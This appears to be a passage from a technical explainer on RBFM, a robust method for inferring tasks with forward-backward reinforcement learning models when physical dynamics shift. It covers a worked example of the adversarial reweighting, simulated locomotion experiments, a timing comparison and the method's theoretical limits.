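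Searching over z requires new trials under the changed conditions, but no retraining of the network. It can succeed only if one of the model's existing policies suits those conditions. In the blocked corridor, the search would find the policy that walks to the green coin, but it would not find a route through the side passage if no policy ever went that way.

*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* removes the need for trials by choosing a cautious z in advance. It starts from behavioural cloning with a forward-backward model, which averages the imitation error over the recorded states. If the dynamics change, the agent will visit those states in different proportions. The robust method, RBFM, therefore chooses z against an adversary that shifts the proportions, within a limit ε, towards the states where the imitation is worst.

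Suppose a recording has four equally common states. One z gives imitation errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and another gives 0.35 everywhere. Ordinary imitation prefers the first, whose average error is 0.3. With ε = 0.25, the adversary can move a quarter of the total weight from an easy state to the hard one, which raises the first average to 0.5 and leaves the second at 0.35, so RBFM chooses the second. A simple version, RBFM-Light, allows any such shift. RBFM-Heavy allows only shifts that some change in the dynamics could produce, so it is less pessimistic.

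The experiments used three simulated bodies and 12 tasks, such as walking, running and jumping. The million steps of exploration used for pretraining and the four demonstrations for each task all came from normal physics. The researchers then changed gravity, mass, friction, motor strength and other properties. RBFM-Heavy generally scored highest, followed by RBFM-Light and then ordinary imitation, and the gaps widened as the changes grew. With high joint friction, the ordinary imitation policy for a running "cheetah" scored close to zero, while the RBFM-Heavy policy still ran.

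The researchers also compared RBFM with two robust imitation methods that train a separate policy for each task. Both versions of RBFM outperformed these methods at every increase in a walker's mass, up to double the normal value. Ordinary imitation with the pretrained model also outperformed them under small and moderate increases, but BE-DROIL, one of the two methods, matched it under large increases.

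| Method | Time per task |
|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation with pretrained model | 1 minute |
| RBFM-Light | 5 minutes |
| RBFM-Heavy | 10 minutes |
| Separate robust policies | 5 h 23 min and 6 h 10 min |

Pretraining took about 14 hours, so RBFM-Heavy saves time overall from the third task onwards. It also needs enough data, since no method was consistently better than the others with 100,000 steps of exploration instead of a million. When the researchers severely limited the quadruped's motor commands, every method failed because no choice of z can increase the force available from the motors.

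The theory behind RBFM covers much smaller changes than the experiments do. At the settings chosen for RBFM-Heavy (ε = 0.8 and γ = 0.99), it guarantees that the adversary's options include every environment whose transition probabilities differ by at most 0.008 at each step. A wall changes the outcome of a step with certainty, and so does a heavier leg in a deterministic simulator, so the evidence for robustness to these changes is empirical. The demonstrations came from a pretrained model of the same kind, so the tested model probably contained a policy close to the demonstrator's. This may not hold for human recordings.

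Like BLS, RBFM finds z by a search, so users cannot combine two tasks by adding their vectors. The search needs demonstrations, and none exist for the mixture. A possible solution is to add the two reward vectors, run the resulting policy in the old environment, and use its recordings as demonstrations for RBFM. The experiments used recordings from a pretrained model successfully, but tested only the standard tasks, not mixtures.
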